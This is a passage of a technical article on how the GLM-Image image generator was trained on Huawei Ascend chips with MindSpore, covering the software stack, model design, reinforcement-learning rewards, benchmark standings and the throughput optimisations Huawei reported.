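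MindSpore has these methods built in, while PyTorch users often get them from additional libraries. MindSpore's developers say that users can turn on automatic parallelism by changing one line of configuration. The autoregressive half of GLM-Image has 9 billion parameters, and its training state fits into one Atlas server, so data and optimiser parallelism would probably have been enough to train it.

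### PyTorch on Ascend

Zhipu could have kept PyTorch by using torch_npu, a plugin Huawei maintains to connect PyTorch to Ascend chips. Huawei's *torch-npu 2.14.0* describes the plugin as reusing PyTorch's existing capabilities. A researcher's code stays largely the same. For a matrix multiplication, the plugin calls a CANN kernel instead of a CUDA kernel. The operator library and everything below it are the same as with MindSpore.

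Chen and colleagues at Huawei used this route to train *MindVL*, with a library from the MindSpeed family. Huawei adapted the core of that family from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's PyTorch-based library for training large models. PyTorch's compiler can also target Ascend. *HIVM* (Tarasov, Trachino and colleagues, 2026), a presentation by Huawei engineers, describes the steps. PyTorch produces a program in Triton, a language OpenAI developed for writing kernels. Huawei's version of Triton, Triton-Ascend, then passes the program through an intermediate form, AscendNPU-IR, to the BiSheng compiler. Triton-Ascend's *installation guide* lists the Atlas 800T A2.

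Because Zhipu used MindSpore, Huawei had to supply the system for calculating gradients, the graph compiler and the methods for splitting a model, as well as the chips and CANN. Training with torch_npu would also have tested the chips and CANN, but it would have relied on PyTorch, which is American in origin. Zhipu's choice therefore makes the run a stronger test of whether a Chinese laboratory can manage without American tools.

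Using MindSpore instead of PyTorch is of limited significance for two reasons. First, PyTorch is open source, and US export rules mostly exempt software that anyone can download, so the US government could not easily have cut off Zhipu's access to it. Second, MindSpore isn't purely Chinese. AKG, its component for generating fused kernels, draws on TVM and Halide, which began at the University of Washington and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AscendNPU-IR uses MLIR, a compiler toolkit that started at Google. Huawei controls MindSpore's development, but it is less independent than if it had written everything itself.

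The choice of MindSpore also limits what other laboratories can learn from GLM-Image. A team with years of PyTorch code would have to rewrite much of it for MindSpore, so a successful run with torch_npu would be a better guide for that team.

### How open CANN is

CANN was closed-source for its first seven years. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish the code, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei is making its Ascend AI GPU software toolkit open-source* describes this as an attempt to compete with CUDA, which is closed except for some parts, including NCCL and CUTLASS. According to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), the company planned to release all CANN operators by late September and the Graph Engine and Ascend C in December. Huawei also promised outside developers 30,000 development boards a year.

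*The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026), a short GMT8 Press news item based on a Huawei press event, reported that the release was complete by February 2026. In a speech quoted in The Digital Insider's *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025), Huawei's Eric Xu had promised only open interfaces for the compiler and the virtual instruction set, with full publication of the rest. In April 2026, Tarasov and colleagues still marked the BiSheng compiler as "Not yet open-sourced". Anyone could download it with CANN, but only as a compiled program, without its source code.

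In August, Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026) reported that Huawei had open-sourced the intermediate form that BiSheng builds on. The engineers' April slides already linked to a repository for it, so the August announcement was probably a formal launch of existing code. The article does not mention the source code of BiSheng's final stage, which generates the machine code.

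The operators matter more to most developers than the compiler, because developers can now read and fix a faulty kernel themselves. Outside researchers have started to use the code. *LiveCANNBench* (2026) draws more than 400 programming tasks for AI coding agents from CANN's repositories and describes testing such agents on CANN as "largely underexplored". Zhipu benefited less from the open code because it finished GLM-Image by mid-January 2026, only weeks after the planned opening of the Graph Engine and Ascend C.

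### Evidence on the software's maturity

According to Chen and colleagues at Huawei, CANN covers the core functions but lacks less common operators, third-party tools and a large community, and simply adapting a CUDA-based framework is expensive and reduces speed. Convolutions, which are common in image networks, ran so inefficiently on CANN 8.0 that the researchers replaced them with equivalent matrix multiplications. The results were still accurate: when they trained a model on the same data with their Ascend software and with Llama-Factory, a tool from the Nvidia ecosystem, the benchmark scores differed by at most 1.5 points.

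University researchers have found much greater inefficiency in MindSpore's library for graph neural networks, which learn from data such as links between people or products (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2026, *AcOrch*). On a 910B, the library used the host to select and collect data, which took 83 to 91% of the time in each training step. In one test, the chip's matrix units were busy only 7.4% of the time. The researchers made training 2.31 times faster on average by changing only the software, so that it divided the work differently between the host and the chip's two types of core. Graph networks need a lot of scattered data for little arithmetic, so the 7.4% figure can't be applied to GLM-Image.

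The most detailed independent account comes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and covers inference. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes two projects on a single server with 16 Ascend 910 devices, each with 64 gigabytes of memory. Yu doesn't specify which 910 variant the server used, but this setup would be consistent with eight two-die 910Cs, so the hardware was probably newer than Zhipu's.

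In the first project, a compressed version of the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about 300 gigabytes, graded twenty other models, each on its answers to tens of thousands of questions. In the second, a 540-gigabyte version that can also process images was tested on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, two sets of questions about pictures and diagrams. Both ran on vLLM-Ascend, a plugin that adapts the widely used inference program vLLM to Huawei's chips.

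Yu had to make twelve changes to the plugin's source code to get the models to start and give correct answers. The code that reserved memory recognised only the text version of the model, so the image version started normally and then crashed on the first real request. Another fault produced wrong results without any error message. DeepSeek's model passes several parallel versions of its intermediate results from layer to layer. Where Yu had divided the layers between two groups of chips, the software merged these versions and then replaced them all with copies of the merged one. Most of the plugin's users don't divide a model in this way, and its developers had apparently never tested doing so with this model. Yu also switched off two features meant to speed up processing across several chips, because they didn't work with image input.

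Some faults were in CANN's kernels. Under sustained load, chips sometimes stopped because a kernel had tried to access a memory address outside the permitted range. The error codes did not help identify the cause. Yu used a separate program to check the service every 30 seconds and restart it after a failure.

The grading service also had limited capacity, with total throughput highest at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, requests piled up, throughput fell, and each stream ran at roughly a fifth of its earlier speed. Yu did not time the same jobs on Nvidia chips, so these figures don't measure how far behind Ascend was.

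Both systems eventually worked. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU and 48.0% on MMMU-Pro, at least as well as its reference version. Yu concludes that the hardware is capable, and that the main difficulty in using it is the engineering needed to get correct results and keep them. The study covers one server and one version of the plugin, and Yu warns that both models were deliberately difficult cases. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. The autoregressive half of GLM-Image has a simpler, dense design that uses all its parameters for every token.

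The kernel faults are the part of Yu's study most relevant to training, because a training run uses the same operator library, runtime and driver. They would also do more damage in training, where a failed chip can hold up hundreds of others and an error that makes the gradients only slightly wrong could go unnoticed for weeks. Most of the other problems in Yu's study would not have affected Zhipu, because the twelve changes were all to an inference plugin that has no role in training with MindSpore, and a training run has no queue of users' requests. A training run also repeats nearly the same calculation many thousands of times, so a team that fixes a fault once benefits for the rest of the run.

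However, training also depends on the backward version of every operator, the optimiser, and the exchange of gradients among many servers, and a study of inference can't reveal weaknesses in these. Zhipu also used an earlier release of CANN than Yu did, probably with more gaps, but unlike Yu, it had Huawei as a partner.

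## The model that was trained, stage by stage

GLM-Image combines an autoregressive generator with a diffusion model. The autoregressive generator treats a picture as a sequence of tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model does with text. The diffusion model starts from random noise and improves the whole picture over many steps. The two parts place different demands on a chip, and so do the stages of training.

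### Why there are two modules

An autoregressive image generator can start from an existing language model, which gives it extensive knowledge of words and the things they describe. But these generators used to produce poor pictures. *X-Omni* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests this was because small errors build up over a long sequence and because converting a picture into tokens loses detail. Most developers had switched to diffusion models, which produce sharper pictures but often misspell the text in them.

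GLM-Image's two modules are meant to combine these strengths. X-Omni, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, has the same division, and Zhipu reused part of that model. Only the tokens connect the two modules, so a laboratory can train each separately, even on different hardware.

### From pixels to semantic tokens

A tokenizer converts pictures into tokens. In X-Omni it consists of an image encoder and a codebook. The encoder, a version of Google's SigLIP 2, turns each patch of the picture into a list of numbers that describes its content. The codebook has 16,384 entries, each of them a list of 2,048 numbers. The tokenizer replaces the description z of a patch with the index of the closest entry:

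token = the k for which ‖z − eₖ‖ is smallest

Geng and colleagues trained the tokenizer on tasks that require understanding a picture, not on reproducing its pixels. The resulting tokens are called semantic because they preserve what is in a patch better than its exact colours and edges.

Each token is an index between 1 and 16,384, which takes 14 bits. At 16-fold compression, it replaces a patch of 16×16 pixels, which takes 6,144 bits at 24 bits per pixel. The token therefore holds less than a four-hundredth of the original data, and the decoder later has to make up plausible detail to replace what the conversion lost.

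Zhipu's model card, *GLM-Image*, credits X-Omni for the weights of both the encoder and the codebook. Zhipu therefore did not have to train a tokenizer from scratch.

### Pre-training the autoregressive module

Zhipu initialized the autoregressive module with the parameters of GLM-4-9B-0414, a language model it had released in April 2025, and then trained the module to produce image tokens.

The first layer of a language model is an embedding table, which gives each text token its own list of numbers. The last layer scores each possible next token. According to the technical post published with GLM-Image, Zhipu froze the text token embeddings and added a new embedding table and output layer for image tokens. Freezing the text embeddings keeps the model's representation of words stable while the layers above adapt to pictures. It also saves some memory, because frozen parameters need no gradients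 or running averages in the optimiser.

The module then learns to predict each image token zᵢ from the prompt and the tokens before it:

loss = − average of log p(zᵢ | prompt, z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁)

A module that guessed at random among the 16,384 tokens would have a loss of log 16,384, or about 9.7. The correct tokens are all known during pre-training, so a chip can process every position in the sequence at once. This produces the large matrix multiplications that suit the 910B best.

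Zhipu trained the module in three stages with increasingly large pictures. The sizes in pixels follow from the number of tokens and the 16-fold compression:

| Stage | Side of a square training image (pixels) | Grid of tokens | Tokens per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 16×16 | 256 |
| 2 | 512 | 32×32 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 512 to 1,024 | 32×32 to 64×64 | 1,024 to 4,096 |

A training image 1,024 pixels wide and high has 1,024 ÷ 16 = 64 tokens along each side, or 4,096 in all. At 54 billion operations per token, it takes about 221 trillion operations. A 910B running at 150 trillion operations per second would need about 1.5 seconds to process it, compared with less than a tenth of a second for an image from the first stage. The module can therefore learn what objects look like from sixteen small images in the time it would take to process one large one.

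Zhipu found that the module followed its instructions less reliably at high resolution. Accumulated errors are a likely cause. If each token had a 0.1% chance of sending the picture off course, a sequence of 256 tokens would stay on course 77% of the time, but one of 4,096 tokens only 2% of the time. Real models can recover from some mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the difference. Another difficulty is that a module working row by row has to generate the top of a poster in fine detail before it has laid out the bottom.

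To address this, Zhipu had the module produce a small draft first. In training, the draft consists of about 256 tokens made from a shrunken copy of the picture with the same proportions. The full-size tokens come after it in the sequence, so the module can use the complete layout when predicting each one. The draft lengthens the largest sequences by 6%, from 4,096 to 4,352 tokens, and the smallest third-stage sequences by 25%.

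The finished pictures are larger than the training images. The model card lists 1,024 to 4,096 tokens for pictures from about 1,024 to 2,048 pixels across, so the decoder turns each token into a block of 32×32 pixels. This explains why the software rejects any size that isn't divisible by 32. In the card's sample code, a picture of 1,024×1,152 pixels needs 32 × 36 = 1,152 tokens after the draft. If each token covered only 16×16 pixels, the largest pictures would need 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096.

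Even so, the sequences in the third stage need a lot of memory. Attention compares each token with the others, so the number of scores grows with the square of the sequence length. A full table of scores has 65,536 entries for 256 tokens and about 19 million for 4,352 tokens. At two bytes per entry, the larger table takes 38 megabytes, and a large model calculates many such tables in every layer. Good attention kernels calculate the table in pieces and never store all of it, but on the 910B each piece still has to pass between the cube and vector cores.

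Mixed image sizes would leave some chips in a cluster idle. The chips combine their gradients at every step, so one with a 1,024-token picture would wait about three-quarters of the time for one with a 4,096-token picture. Geng and colleagues packed their training data into sequences of 16,384 tokens so that every chip gets the same number. One pack could hold three of GLM-Image's longest sequences or about twelve of the shortest from its third stage, with some room for the prompts. The work would still be somewhat uneven because attention takes more computation per token in a large picture.

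Varying sizes also work poorly with MindSpore's Graph mode, because a new sequence length can force it to recompile. Dynamic mode avoids this but leaves more work to the host.

### The diffusion decoder

The decoder builds on CogView4, an earlier diffusion model from Zhipu, according to *Refining Words in Pictures*. It is a transformer, like the autoregressive module, but it processes all parts of the picture together. It works on latents, a compressed grid of numbers that another network then converts into pixels. Such networks usually rely on convolutions, which Huawei's researchers found slow on CANN 8.0.

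Zhipu trained the decoder with flow matching. In each training example, the software mixes the latents of a real picture with random noise:

xₜ = (1 − t) × noise + t × picture

Here t is a random number between 0, for pure noise, and 1, for the clean picture. The direction from the noise to the picture, called the velocity, is the same all along this line:

v = picture − noise

The decoder predicts v from the mixture and t. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and correct values of v.

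A single number in the latents might be 0.8 in the picture and −0.4 in the noise. Halfway along, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is 1.2. To create a picture, the software starts from noise and moves a short distance in the predicted direction, then the decoder makes a new prediction. If the prediction stayed at 1.2, each of the 50 steps in Zhipu's sample code would add 1.2 ÷ 50 = 0.024, taking the number from −0.4 to 0.8. In practice the prediction changes from step to step, because pure noise contains no information about the picture and the early predictions are rough.

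The decoder relies on the autoregressive module's tokens for the content of the picture. Its grid is finer than the token grid, so the software first enlarges the token grid to match. *Four-Step Text-Bearing Image Generation via Distillation with Local Response Regularization* (2026), a paper on speeding up GLM-Image, lists the decoder's inputs as the current latents, the tokens, features for the text to be drawn in the image, and the timestep t. The list does not include the full prompt, so if the autoregressive module leaves out a dog the user asked for, the decoder has no other instruction to draw one.

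The image tokens alone don't carry enough detail to draw text accurately. A Chinese character 32 pixels high may occupy a single token, and the codebook's 16,384 entries have to cover fur, sky and faces as well as the more than 8,000 characters on China's standard list. GLM-Image therefore has a small glyph encoder, Glyph-ByT5, which represents the shape of each character. The software extracts any text in quotation marks from the prompt and sends it through this encoder to the decoder, so users have to put quotation marks around the words they want drawn.

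In training, the decoder needs only one randomly chosen t per example, so the work again consists of large matrix multiplications. Generating a picture takes much more computation because the 7-billion-parameter network runs at every step. According to the model card, running the model still takes a lot of computing resources because optimisation for this architecture is limited. The speed-up paper leaves the tokens and glyph features unchanged and retrains only the decoder, so that it finishes in four steps.

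### Reinforcement learning

When the decoder is trained separately, it learns from tokens that the tokenizer extracted from real pictures. In use, it receives tokens generated by the autoregressive module, which contain mistakes absent from the decoder's training data. X-Omni (Geng et al.) used reinforcement learning to close this gap, keeping the decoder fixed and rewarding the autoregressive module for tokens that led to good pictures.

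Both X-Omni and GLM-Image use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model generates a group of pictures for the same prompt, and scoring programs give each one a reward. The algorithm then compares each picture with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four pictures score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the choices behind the better two more probable and those behind the other two less probable. GRPO limits how much each update can gain from changing these probabilities, and in X-Omni it also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Because GRPO compares each picture with the rest of its group, it saves memory by not needing the second large network that some older methods use to estimate what score to expect.

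Reinforcement learning improved X-Omni substantially, and its rewards soon exceeded those from generating several pictures with the earlier model and keeping the best. Geng and colleagues note that this kind of selection is often hard to beat in language models, and they attribute the difference partly to the better fit between the two modules.

Zhipu applied GRPO to each module separately. *Refining Words in Pictures* describes three rewards for each. For the autoregressive module, a vision-language model scored how well the picture matched the prompt, text-recognition software checked whether the words were legible, and HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences, rated visual appeal. For the decoder, the rewards concerned details. LPIPS measured how closely a picture resembled a reference image, text-recognition software again checked the words, and another model scored the anatomy of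 hands.

These rewards matter for interpreting GLM-Image's best result, on CVTG-2K, because that test also uses text-recognition software to count correct words. Zhipu had thus trained both modules on something close to what the test measures. This is a legitimate goal, since users want correct words, but the software can count a word as correct even if it looks ugly or out of place.

Reinforcement learning uses hardware differently from pre-training because the model has to generate its own training data. It generates tokens one at a time, since each depends on those before it, whereas pre-training processes all positions at once. For every new token, a chip has to read all 18 gigabytes of the autoregressive module's parameters, which takes a 910B about 11 milliseconds at 1.6 terabytes per second. A full-size sequence of 4,352 tokens would therefore take at least 49 seconds. In pre-training,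 the same chip could process that sequence in about 1.6 seconds, including backpropagation.

The usual remedy is to generate many pictures at once, so that each read of the parameters is used for all of them. Each picture adds about one operation per byte read, and a 910B2 needs about 235 operations per byte to keep its cube cores busy, so the batch should contain about 235 pictures. Each picture also needs memory for the intermediate results of its earlier tokens, which limits the batch size.

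X-Omni gives a rough idea of how many pictures reinforcement learning can involve. Its reinforcement learning lasted 200 steps, with a batch size of 512 and 16 pictures per prompt. If the batch size refers to prompts, that is 8,192 pictures per step and about 1.6 million in total. If it refers to pictures, the total is about 102,000.

The rewards apply to finished pictures, so reinforcement learning for the autoregressive module also requires running the decoder to produce each picture and the reward models to score it. vLLM's *zai-org/GLM-Image*, a guide to running the model on Nvidia GPUs, puts the weights of the whole model at about 33 gigabytes. They would fit in the 64 gigabytes of memory on a 910B, but would leave much less room for a large batch than if the modules ran on separate chips.

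### How good the finished model is

The table below shows part of Zhipu's own comparison with other models, published in January 2026. Qwen-Image-2512 and Z-Image are open models from Alibaba, while Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) and Nano Banana 2.0 (Google) are proprietary. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GLM-Image | Qwen-Image-2512 | Z-Image | Seedream 4.5 | Nano Banana 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
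| CVTG-2K, share of words correct | 0.9116 | 0.8604 | 0.8671 | 0.8990 | 0.7788 |
| CVTG-2K, match between picture and prompt | 0.7877 | 0.7819 | 0.7969 | 0.8069 | 0.7372 |
| LongText-Bench, English | 0.952 | 0.956 | 0.935 | 0.989 | 0.981 |
| LongText-Bench, Chinese | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.936 | 0.987 | 0.949 |
| OneIG-Bench, English | 0.528 | 0.530 | 0.546 | 0.576 | 0.578 |
| OneIG-Bench, Chinese | 0.511 | 0.515 | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.567 |
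| DPG-Bench | 84.78 | 87.20 | 88.14 | 88.63 | 87.16 |

The first row best supports the description "state of the art", because GLM-Image outscored the proprietary models too. But on the same pictures, it ranked seventh of nine in how well the whole image matched the prompt. On LongText-Bench, it led the open models in Chinese and was just behind Qwen-Image-2512 in English. That test has only 160 prompts, so a difference of 0.004 means little.

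GLM-Image was average at best on the broader tests. Seven models scored higher on the English part of OneIG-Bench, and eight did on DPG-Bench. X-Omni, the source of its tokenizer, had reached 87.65 on DPG-Bench half a year earlier, although its developers ran that test themselves, perhaps with different settings. On LongText-Bench, GLM-Image scored far higher than X-Omni, which got 0.900 in English and 0.814 in Chinese. These results are consistent with the model card, according to which GLM-Image is comparable to mainstream diffusion models in general image quality and has an advantage in text and in pictures that require a lot of knowledge.

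The tests measure different things. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares benchmarks and lists CVTG-2K and LongText-Bench as covering only text rendering, and DPG-Bench as covering the meaning of the picture but neither text nor beauty. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on a competing open model, cautions that LongText-Bench mainly rewards correct transcription and does not by itself measure visual quality. DPG-Bench has weaknesses too. It puts GLM-Image only 0.6 points above Janus-Pro, an older DeepSeek model that people who compare pictures rate far lower.

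These scores come from the developer and cover a single month in a fast-moving field. Several later rankings come from outside Zhipu, the most detailed from a competitor, Alibaba. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models the same 1,000 prompts and scored the pictures with a judge model trained on more than 130,000 examples rated by people with art-school training. GLM-Image came last with Chinese prompts, at 48.19 out of 100, against 64.69 for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. It was weakest in following the prompt and did slightly better than the original Qwen-Image in picture quality and realism. Alibaba had an interest in the result, but it ranked its own Qwen-Image only two places above GLM-Image, at 49.23. The judge model's ranking of the 18 models agreed closely with that of human experts.

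Other rankings rely on votes. Visitors to the website Arena see two pictures made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose the better one. The site turns these choices into ratings. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which reproduces Arena's figures, lists GLM-Image as 40th of 46 models in the overall ranking in February 2026, a few weeks after its release.

Arena also ranks models by type of prompt, which gives a fairer test of what Zhipu claimed. In the text-rendering category, Arena (2026) had Zhipu's model in 42nd place out of 54 in April, with a rating of 1,034. Seven models with downloadable weights were above it, five of them by more than the margin of error. The top model had a rating of 1,292. On the usual scale for such ratings,

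chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rival's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

so GLM-Image would win about 18% of comparisons with it. The result doesn't contradict the one from CVTG-2K, because voters judge the whole picture and may prefer an attractive poster with one wrong letter to a dull one without mistakes. But it does limit the claim to accurate spelling.

By September 2026, GLM-Image ranked 104th of 165 models on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, which also uses blind votes. Its rating was 889, close to the original Qwen-Image's 888. Many of the models above it were newer, but FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model from November 2025, was older and had a rating of 1,000. At those ratings, GLM-Image would win about 35% of comparisons with it. In late November, Arena ranked GLM-Image 81st of 88 in its category for art, where accurate text matters less.

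The ratings show that the training produced a working model, about as popular with voters as one that Alibaba had released five months earlier. It's impossible to tell from these rankings whether Huawei's hardware made the model better or worse, since Zhipu hasn't disclosed the training data or published a matching run on Nvidia chips. A chip that calculates correctly should produce much the same model as any other, given the same data, design and number of training steps.

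## The engineering problems reported and the remedies

The chips probably had little influence on what GLM-Image learned, but they had a large influence on how long the training took. The fullest public account of how Huawei's software shortened it is the post that the MindSpore project published on the day of the release. It covers three problems of speed and one of stability:

| Problem | Remedy | Reported gain |
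|---|---|---|
| The host issues operators too slowly | Pipelined dispatch | Training performance up 20% |
| Computation and communication wait for each other | Separate streams with shared memory | Training performance up 10% |
| Exchanges in tensor parallelism delay the computation | COC, a fused operator | Communication efficiency up 15% |
| The loss oscillates late in diffusion training | AdamW fused with a moving average | No figure |

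"Training performance" presumably means the number of examples the cluster processes per second. The post gives no baseline, cluster size or absolute speed. The percentages are gains over an unoptimised Huawei set-up, not over Nvidia hardware.

### Supplying the chip with operators

According to the MindSpore project, a single host thread in dynamic mode often couldn't prepare operators as fast as the chips executed them. The chips and much of the host's computing power sat idle.

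MindSpore's *Multi-level Pipeline* divides the preparation into three tasks: InferShape, which determines the output's size; Resize, which determines tiles and memory needs; and Launch. Each task has its own queue, so the host can launch one operator while it chooses tiles for the next. For GLM-Image, the developers also ran this work at the same time as the Python code.

The host can prepare the next operator before the chip has run the current one, because the size of a result rarely depends on the numbers in it. For example, a 2×3 matrix times a 3×4 matrix always gives a 2×4 matrix.

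Suppose, with invented figures, that each operator needs 40 microseconds of Python, 30 for sizes and tiles, and 30 for the launch. The chip then takes 60 microseconds to carry it out. All times in the table are in microseconds from the start:

| Operator | Launch complete, one thread | Chip at work, one thread | Launch complete, pipelined | Chip at work, pipelined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100–160 | 100 | 100–160 |
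| 2 | 200 | 200–260 | 140 | 160–220 |
| 3 | 300 | 300–360 | 180 | 220–280 |

With one thread, the chip gets an operator every 100 microseconds and is idle for 40 of those microseconds. The pipeline takes just as long to deliver the first operator, but then delivers one every 40 microseconds, faster than the chip can use them. Over a long run, this chip would do 67% more work.

The reported gain of 20% is smaller, presumably because a real training step also contains large matrix multiplications, which give the host time to queue later operations. If the pipeline made training 1.2 times as fast, each step took 1 ÷ 1.2 = 83% of its earlier time, so the chips had previously spent at least a sixth of each step waiting for the host.

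The pipeline stalls whenever the host needs a number that the chip hasn't calculated yet. Huawei's Pangu Team describes such a case in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from the training of a 718-billion-parameter language model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The host couldn't arrange an exchange of tokens until the chips had sent it the number of tokens each part of the model would receive. The engineers moved a large matrix multiplication forward in the schedule so that the chips had work to do during the wait. The autoregressive half of GLM-Image is a dense model, so it avoids this particular problem.

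The Pangu Team also found that host delays occur on different servers at different times, which makes them worse in a large cluster. One late server holds up the rest, so if each of 100 servers had a 1% chance of a delay in a given step, 63% of steps would be late. The team tied processes to particular processor cores and removed some of the operators that forced host and chip to wait for each other.

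Pipelined dispatch is an existing MindSpore feature that Huawei did not develop specially for GLM-Image. The documentation for MindSpore 2.6 already described the three queues, and the release notes for version 2.7 mention a "multi-stage pipelining runtime" for dynamic mode. Version 2.5 had removed redundant work from the backward calculation, which made dynamic mode up to 30% faster when input sizes vary. That change helped SDXL, an image generator, and would also suit GLM-Image's mixed picture sizes. The 20% may therefore be the difference between having an existing feature on and off.

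PyTorch users on Nvidia chips have the same problem with small operators. PyTorch also lets the host run ahead of the chip, and it calculates gradients in C++ on a separate thread, so the slow Python code mainly affects the forward calculation. When that isn't enough, users can have PyTorch's compiler fuse small operators or use CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of operations once and launch it as a whole. According to OpenXLA's *CUDA Graph Multi-Streaming in XLA*, the CUDA runtime determines where each operation in a graph runs, and independent operations can run concurrently. But a recorded graph normally requires inputs of fixed size, which is awkward for a model trained on pictures of many sizes.

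MindSpore gives each thread a different task and uses a single queue for kernel launches. This avoids the inefficiency of launching kernels from many threads. *Multithreading and CUDA Concurrency* (2021), a set of training slides from the US supercomputing centre OLCF, describes launching from many threads as less efficient on Nvidia GPUs than filling several streams from one thread.

### Computing and communicating at the same time

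If calculations and data exchanges share one stream, they run one at a time, so either the arithmetic units or the links between chips are always idle. The MindSpore project lists several kinds of data exchange in multimodal training, including synchronising text gradients and broadcasting image features to other chips.

The remedy was to run communication in its own stream. This works well in backpropagation, which goes from the last layer to the first, because a chip can send one layer's gradients to the other chips while it calculates the gradients for the layer before it.

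In an invented example with four layers, each layer's gradients take 300 microseconds to calculate and 200 to exchange. With one stream, the total is 4 × 500 = 2,000 microseconds. With two streams, the calculations run without a break from 0 to 1,200 microseconds, while the exchanges run from 300 to 500, 600 to 800, 900 to 1,100 and 1,200 to 1,400. Only the last exchange adds to the total, which falls to 1,400 microseconds.

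The communication stream must not send a gradient before the chip has finished calculating it. The software therefore places an event, or marker, in the computing stream after the calculation, and the communication stream waits for that event. According to MindSpore's *Multi-stream Concurrency*, the framework identifies the communication operators in a graph, assigns them to streams and adds the events automatically.

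Sharing memory between the streams is riskier. In the example above, the first exchange runs from 300 to 500 microseconds. The host works ahead of the chip, so it may already have marked that gradient's memory as free. If the computing stream writes a new result there at 350 microseconds, some of the numbers the chip sends in the remaining 150 microseconds are wrong. The run doesn't crash, and the only symptom may be that the model learns slightly worse.

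MindSpore's *Illustration of stream management* shows the same mistake in a short code example and explains how the framework prevents it. When an operator in one stream uses memory from another, MindSpore attaches an event to that memory and keeps it reserved until the other stream is done. If memory runs out, MindSpore waits for all such events and then releases the memory. Both streams can therefore share one pool and reuse memory the other has finished with. PyTorch usually keeps freed memory for the stream that first requested it, and programmers who pass data between streams may have to call `record_stream` to prevent the same error.

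MindSpore also gave separate streams to different groups of communicating chips, so that exchanges over different links could run at the same time. For example, if an exchange inside a server takes 200 microseconds over HCCS and an unrelated one between servers takes 600 over RoCE, both finish in 600 microseconds instead of the 800 they would take on a shared stream.

All this has been normal practice on Nvidia chips for years. PyTorch's standard tool for data parallelism groups gradients into batches and sends them in a separate stream while backpropagation continues. A large PyTorch run with everything in one stream would be badly set up, so the reported 10% is better seen as catching up with established practice than as an advantage of Ascend.

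### Cutting a multiplication into blocks

Separate streams don't help when the next calculation needs the data being exchanged. This happens constantly in tensor parallelism, which splits single matrix multiplications across chips. After a row split, the ReduceScatter operation adds the chips' partial sums and leaves each chip with a share of the total. Before the next multiplication, AllGather collects the shares so that every chip has the complete input.

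COC, short for communication over computation, splits both the multiplication and the exchange into blocks. The chip calculates the second block while it sends the first. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a multiplication takes 800 microseconds and the exchange after it takes 400. Run one after the other, they take 1,200 microseconds. Split into four blocks, the multiplication takes 200 microseconds per block and runs from 0 to 800. The exchanges take 100 microseconds each and start at 200, 400, 600 and 800, so the last one ends at 900 and the chip waits 100 microseconds for communication instead of 400.

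The Pangu Team reports almost exactly this effect on real chips. With four blocks, the communication time that did not overlap with computation fell to about a quarter, and computation slowed only a little.

Using more blocks doesn't always help, because each exchange has a fixed startup time, small matrices use the cube cores less efficiently, and simultaneous computing and sending slow each other down by sharing memory bandwidth. Huawei Ascend's *MC² Operator Performance Optimization*, a guide to a closely related type of operator, gives a measured example from the Atlas A2 generation. Eight chips multiply 4,096×3,072 and 3,072×8,192 matrices and then add their results together. The multiplication took 803 microseconds and the exchange took 1,071, for a total of 1,874. The fused operator took 1,262 microseconds, 32.7% less.

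Because the exchange took longer than the multiplication, the engineers wanted it to start early and run without a break. They divided the 4,096 rows into a first block of 512 and four blocks of 896. Calculating the first block takes about 100 microseconds, an eighth of the 803 needed for the full multiplication, and the exchanges fill most of the remaining 1,160 microseconds. That is longer than the 1,071 microseconds the exchange took originally, because splitting it into pieces adds time.

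The measurement also supports Huawei's description of the links inside the server. To add eight copies of the 67-megabyte result matrix, each chip has to send at least 117 megabytes. Doing so in 1,071 microseconds requires about 110 gigabytes per second in each direction, more than three times what PCIe can carry, so the chips in this test must have used HCCS.

MindSpore reports that COC improves "communication efficiency" by 15% but does not define the term. The effect on the whole run depends on how much communication was still exposed, meaning not overlapped with computation. If exposed communication takes up 20% of a step and becomes 1.15 times as fast, it shrinks to 17.4% of the original step time, saving 2.6%. If separate streams have already reduced the exposed part to 5%, the same speedup saves about 0.7%.

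It is also unclear how much Zhipu needed tensor parallelism, since the autoregressive module's training state fits into one server without it. But long sequences of image tokens produce large intermediate results, and dividing the matrices is one way to make room for them in memory. The MindSpore project describes COC as part of CANN's operator library but doesn't say in which training stage Zhipu used it.

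Nvidia's Megatron-LM library can also overlap multiplications and exchanges in this way, and PyTorch has an experimental version. PyTorch users on Ascend can do this without switching to MindSpore. Huawei Cloud's *Configuration Optimization* (2025) explains that the `use-ascend-coc` setting in MindSpeed turns it on.

### Averaging the parameters

The last remedy concerns the quality of the result more than speed. Late in diffusion training, when there is little left to learn, random noise in the examples can push the parameters back and forth around a good value, making the loss oscillate.

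A common solution is an exponential moving average (EMA), a second copy of the parameters that changes very slowly. The documentation for CANN's *ApplyFusedEmaAdam* operator gives the rule, here with its default setting:

new average = 0.9999 × old average + 0.0001 × new parameter

If a parameter alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, the average settles near 1.0 and moves by only about 0.00001 at each step. But the average also responds slowly to a lasting change in a parameter, taking about 6,900 steps to cover half the distance to the new value, so it is most useful late in a long run.

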